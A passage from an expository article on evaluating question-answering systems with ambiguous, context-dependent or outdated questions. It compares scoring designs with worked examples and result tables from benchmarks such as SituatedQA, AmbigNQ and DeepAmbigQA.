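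String match and Disambig-F1 also reward coverage without directly penalising false additions. When asked who won the mayoral race in St Petersburg, Florida, one system answered that Rick Kriseman won in 2016 and Rick Baker won in 2017. There was no election in 2016, and Kriseman beat Baker in 2017. The listed answers are Kriseman for 2017 and 2013, and Bill Foster for 2009. Because the response contains "Kriseman", it matches two of the three answers and gets two thirds of the credit under string match.

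### Supplying the missing context

Benchmark builders can also keep the user's wording and tell the model when or where the question is asked. *SITUATEDQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) attaches a date or a place to each question. For "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?", the answer is Reggie Miller if the date is 2005 and Ray Allen if it is 2014. For "When was the last time states were created?", the answer is 1959 if the place is the United States and 1 October 1996 if it is Nigeria.

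To find such questions, Zhang and Choi asked crowdworkers whether the answer could change with time or place. A question counted as dependent if at least two of them said yes. A later group found the answers for each date or place, and other workers checked them. Agreement is given as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators:

| Context | Questions labelled | Depended on it | Agreement on dependence | Agreement when checking answers |
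| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 8,972 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Place | 2,395 | 43% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Annotators agreed well beyond chance but still often disagreed. For example, they split over "When were electric trains introduced" because it could refer to the first electric train anywhere or the first in the user's country.

The shares overstate how common these questions are. Zhang and Choi deliberately chose many questions with answers in tables, and such questions depend on time much more often than others. They also created questions that depend on place by deleting place names from existing questions, because few such questions had survived the original annotation. They estimate that roughly 16.5% of NQ-open questions depend on time or place.

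Supplying a date removes only one kind of ambiguity. For 18 September 2019, the gold answer to "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?" is 10. The ninth season premiered that day, so the count seems to include a season that the network had ordered but not yet shown. A model that answered 9 would score zero. When Zhang and Choi answered 100 time-dependent and 100 place-dependent questions themselves, they matched the gold answer on only 57% and 34% of them, respectively. The mismatches were often due to remaining ambiguity or a different way of writing the same answer.

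### The same response under each design

The question about the mayor of St Petersburg shows how much the design matters. Suppose a model answers "Rick Kriseman":

| Design | What earns full credit | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gold answer, which happens to be Foster | Foster | 0 |
| Any listed answer | Kriseman or Foster | 1 |
| Every answer, by answer-level F1 | Kriseman and Foster | 0.67 |
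| Every answer, by ASQA's DR | A paragraph explaining all three elections | At most about 0.20 |
| Date supplied: 2018 | Kriseman | 1 |
| Date supplied: 2012 | Foster | 0 |

The DR score is low because the response is short. Its Disambig-F1 can't exceed 2/3, since it is wrong for 2009. Compared with a human paragraph of 65 words, about the average length, two matching words give a ROUGE-L of 0.06. The DR score is the square root of the product of these two scores, so it is at most √(0.67 × 0.06), or 0.20.

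Zhang and Choi measured a similar effect by scoring the same responses in two ways. A retrieval system that didn't receive the date or place gave the right answer for the intended place 6.1% of the time, but 22.6% of its responses were right for some place on the list. For dates, the scores were 19.4% and 28.1%. The system often assumed that the user was in the United States, and accepting any listed answer would have counted most of those mistakes as correct.

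### Ambiguous questions become easier to pass

Accepting any listed answer avoids unfairly giving a valid answer zero, but it gives ambiguous questions an unfair advantage, because each extra answer is another chance to score. Suppose a model can answer each reading correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and gives a correct answer if it has one. Its chance of scoring on a question with n readings is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.6, it scores 60% on clear questions, 84% on questions with two readings and 94% on questions with three.

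Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, point out this advantage in a study of whether a model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. They scored five models on three datasets, comparing each response with every gold answer and keeping the best match. These are the ranges across the five models, as marked by a small judge model:

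| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy on unambiguous questions | Accuracy on ambiguous questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigNQ | 2,002 | 48% to 67% | 45% to 65% |
| TriviaQA | 7,993 | 67% to 86% | 58% to 80% |
| NCQA | 100 | 17% to 56% | 100% |

On AmbigNQ and TriviaQA, every model did worse on the ambiguous questions, even though the scoring rule favours them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that these questions are harder in general. That is reasonable if the gold answer lists are nearly complete. Otherwise, some of the gap comes from correct answers that are marked wrong because they aren't on the list.

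The gap is wider on TriviaQA (6 to 9 percentage points) than on AmbigNQ (2 to 5). One likely reason is that TriviaQA's gold lists mostly contain different names for a single answer, so the rule does little to raise scores on its ambiguous questions. TriviaQA's ambiguity labels are also less certain. A language model assigned them, and the paper reports that about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, but its average scores imply that nearly half are labeled ambiguous.

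NCQA is the extreme case. It contains yes/no questions from fact-checking sources, and a question counts as ambiguous if the evidence conflicts. Both "yes" and "no" are gold answers to ambiguous questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", so random guessing would score 100% on them. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 85% to 92%, but the averages imply that only 18 of the 100 questions were unambiguous, and those 18 account for all the differences between the models. The weakest model answered three of the 18 correctly, while random guessing would average nine.

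Requiring every answer would make such questions informative again, since the model would have to report that the evidence conflicts.

### Lists are never certain to be complete

Nobody can prove that a list of valid answers is complete. In A2Search, Zhang and colleagues used an automatic search and found supported answers missing from the gold lists of several benchmarks. A more thorough search might have found others.

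Generating answer lists from a database can make them more complete. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to build questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and compute the answers. If a name is ambiguous, the program repeats the steps for everything that shares it. The question "Which films were directed by one of the cast members of City of God?" therefore has one set of answers for the 2002 film and another for the 2011 film.

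These lists have gaps too. In one example, the question is which actors have worked with both Martin Scorsese and Quentin Tarantino. The printed list has seven names but omits Samuel L. Jackson, who appears in *Goodfellas* and *Pulp Fiction*. The size of his part in *Goodfellas* can't be the reason, because the list includes Jonah Hill, who has a tiny part in Tarantino's *Django Unchained*.

The effect of a missing answer depends on the design. If any listed answer counts, a model loses credit only when it gives the missing one. If the model has to give every valid answer, a more complete response can score lower than a less complete one. Suppose a question has three valid answers but the list contains only two. A model that gives all three has an answer-level F1 of 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.8, while a model that gives only the two listed answers scores 1.

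Some questions have too many valid answers to list. Lee, Park and colleagues store a single representative answer for each open-ended question in their dataset. It serves as an example of a good response, but a program can't fairly score other responses against it.

### Answers that expire

Ken Welch won the St Petersburg mayoral election in 2021. AmbigNQ's list of accepted answers stops at 2017, so a model that answers "Ken Welch" scores zero whether the benchmark accepts any listed answer or requires them all.

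Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, tried to measure how often gold answers go out of date. They used a language model to select time-sensitive questions from five benchmarks and an automatic system to search the web for current answers. By July 2025, the gold answers to 24% of these questions in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA no longer matched the answers it found.

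These figures are probably too high. People who checked 105 of the retrieved answers found that about 10% didn't reflect the evidence, and a wrong "current" answer usually makes a sound gold answer look outdated. Correcting for this would lower the figure for Natural Questions to about 15%. The BoolQ figure is even harder to believe. Jiang and colleagues report that 64% of its time-sensitive answers are out of date, but its questions all have yes/no answers, so even random answers would disagree with only about half of them.

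They also counted how often a model gave the current answer and lost credit because the gold answer was outdated. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, this happened 10% to 16% of the time for seven of the eight models and 24.1% of the time for GPT-4o-mini. The higher figure would mean that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed. But GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the Wikipedia search results, which may explain why its own answers matched them so often.

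Outdated answers are much less of a problem when the benchmark supplies a passage, because a reading-comprehension benchmark tests whether a model can tell what the passage supports. Jiang and colleagues found that models gave more outdated answers to BoolQ questions when shown the passages, and they treat this as a fault of the old text. But a model that follows an old passage has read it correctly, provided the instructions make clear that the answer should come from the passage.

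When a question has no accompanying passage, adding a fixed date keeps its gold answer valid permanently but changes what the benchmark tests. Zhang and Choi's retrieval system gave the current answer to 19.5% of questions and the previous answer to only 6.2%, so a benchmark with old dates partly measures recall of outdated facts.

Models can also state when their answer holds. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scored eight models on both the answer and its time reference. Scores on its Wikipedia questions were 21.7% lower on average than when only the answer counted, because models often gave a correct answer with a wrong date.

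### Reporting two scores

Some recent benchmarks report clear and ambiguous questions separately. Ji and colleagues built 1,800 of each and required models to find every answer with a search tool. Recall is the share of listed answers that the model found, and exact match requires the whole list:

| Model | Recall, clear | Recall, ambiguous | Exact match, clear | Exact match, ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
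| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 7B | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, had trouble mainly with missing answers. The answers it gave were nearly always right (precision was 0.93 on clear questions and 0.91 on ambiguous ones). When Ji and colleagues had it clarify the question before searching, its recall on ambiguous questions rose by 0.13, more than half of the gap, so it had probably overlooked readings that it could have found.

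The ten models ranked in almost the same order by recall on both sets, except for the distilled DeepSeek model, which fell from sixth to ninth. It beat Qwen3-4B on clear questions but found far fewer answers when a name was ambiguous. A benchmark cleaned of ambiguous questions would not reveal this weakness, and neither would a single average.

Su and Cardie also found a fairly stable ranking. Without retrieved passages, their ten models averaged 54% on clear questions and 46% on ambiguous ones; with passages, the averages were 67% and 55%. The five models that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested on AmbigNQ ranked in the same order on both kinds of question. A cleaned benchmark would therefore usually have been good enough for choosing the model that answers best, but it would not have shown which model asks for clarification.

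The size of the gap between the two scores is harder to interpret than the rankings. The ambiguous questions in Ji and colleagues' benchmark need fewer reasoning steps on average but have more answers (10.3 against 8.8), so ambiguity alone doesn't explain a lower exact-match score. *MARCH* (2025) doesn't allow this comparison because it includes only ambiguous questions, which it takes from MuSiQue and gives a short answer for each reading and one long answer.

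A fairer comparison would use the same facts in both sets, which AmbigNQ's rewritten questions make possible. Su and Cardie's sample has 2,460 of them for its 575 ambiguous questions. If a model correctly answers the clear versions about both kinds of crust but names only granite when asked the original question, it can give both answers but has left out the one for the other reading.
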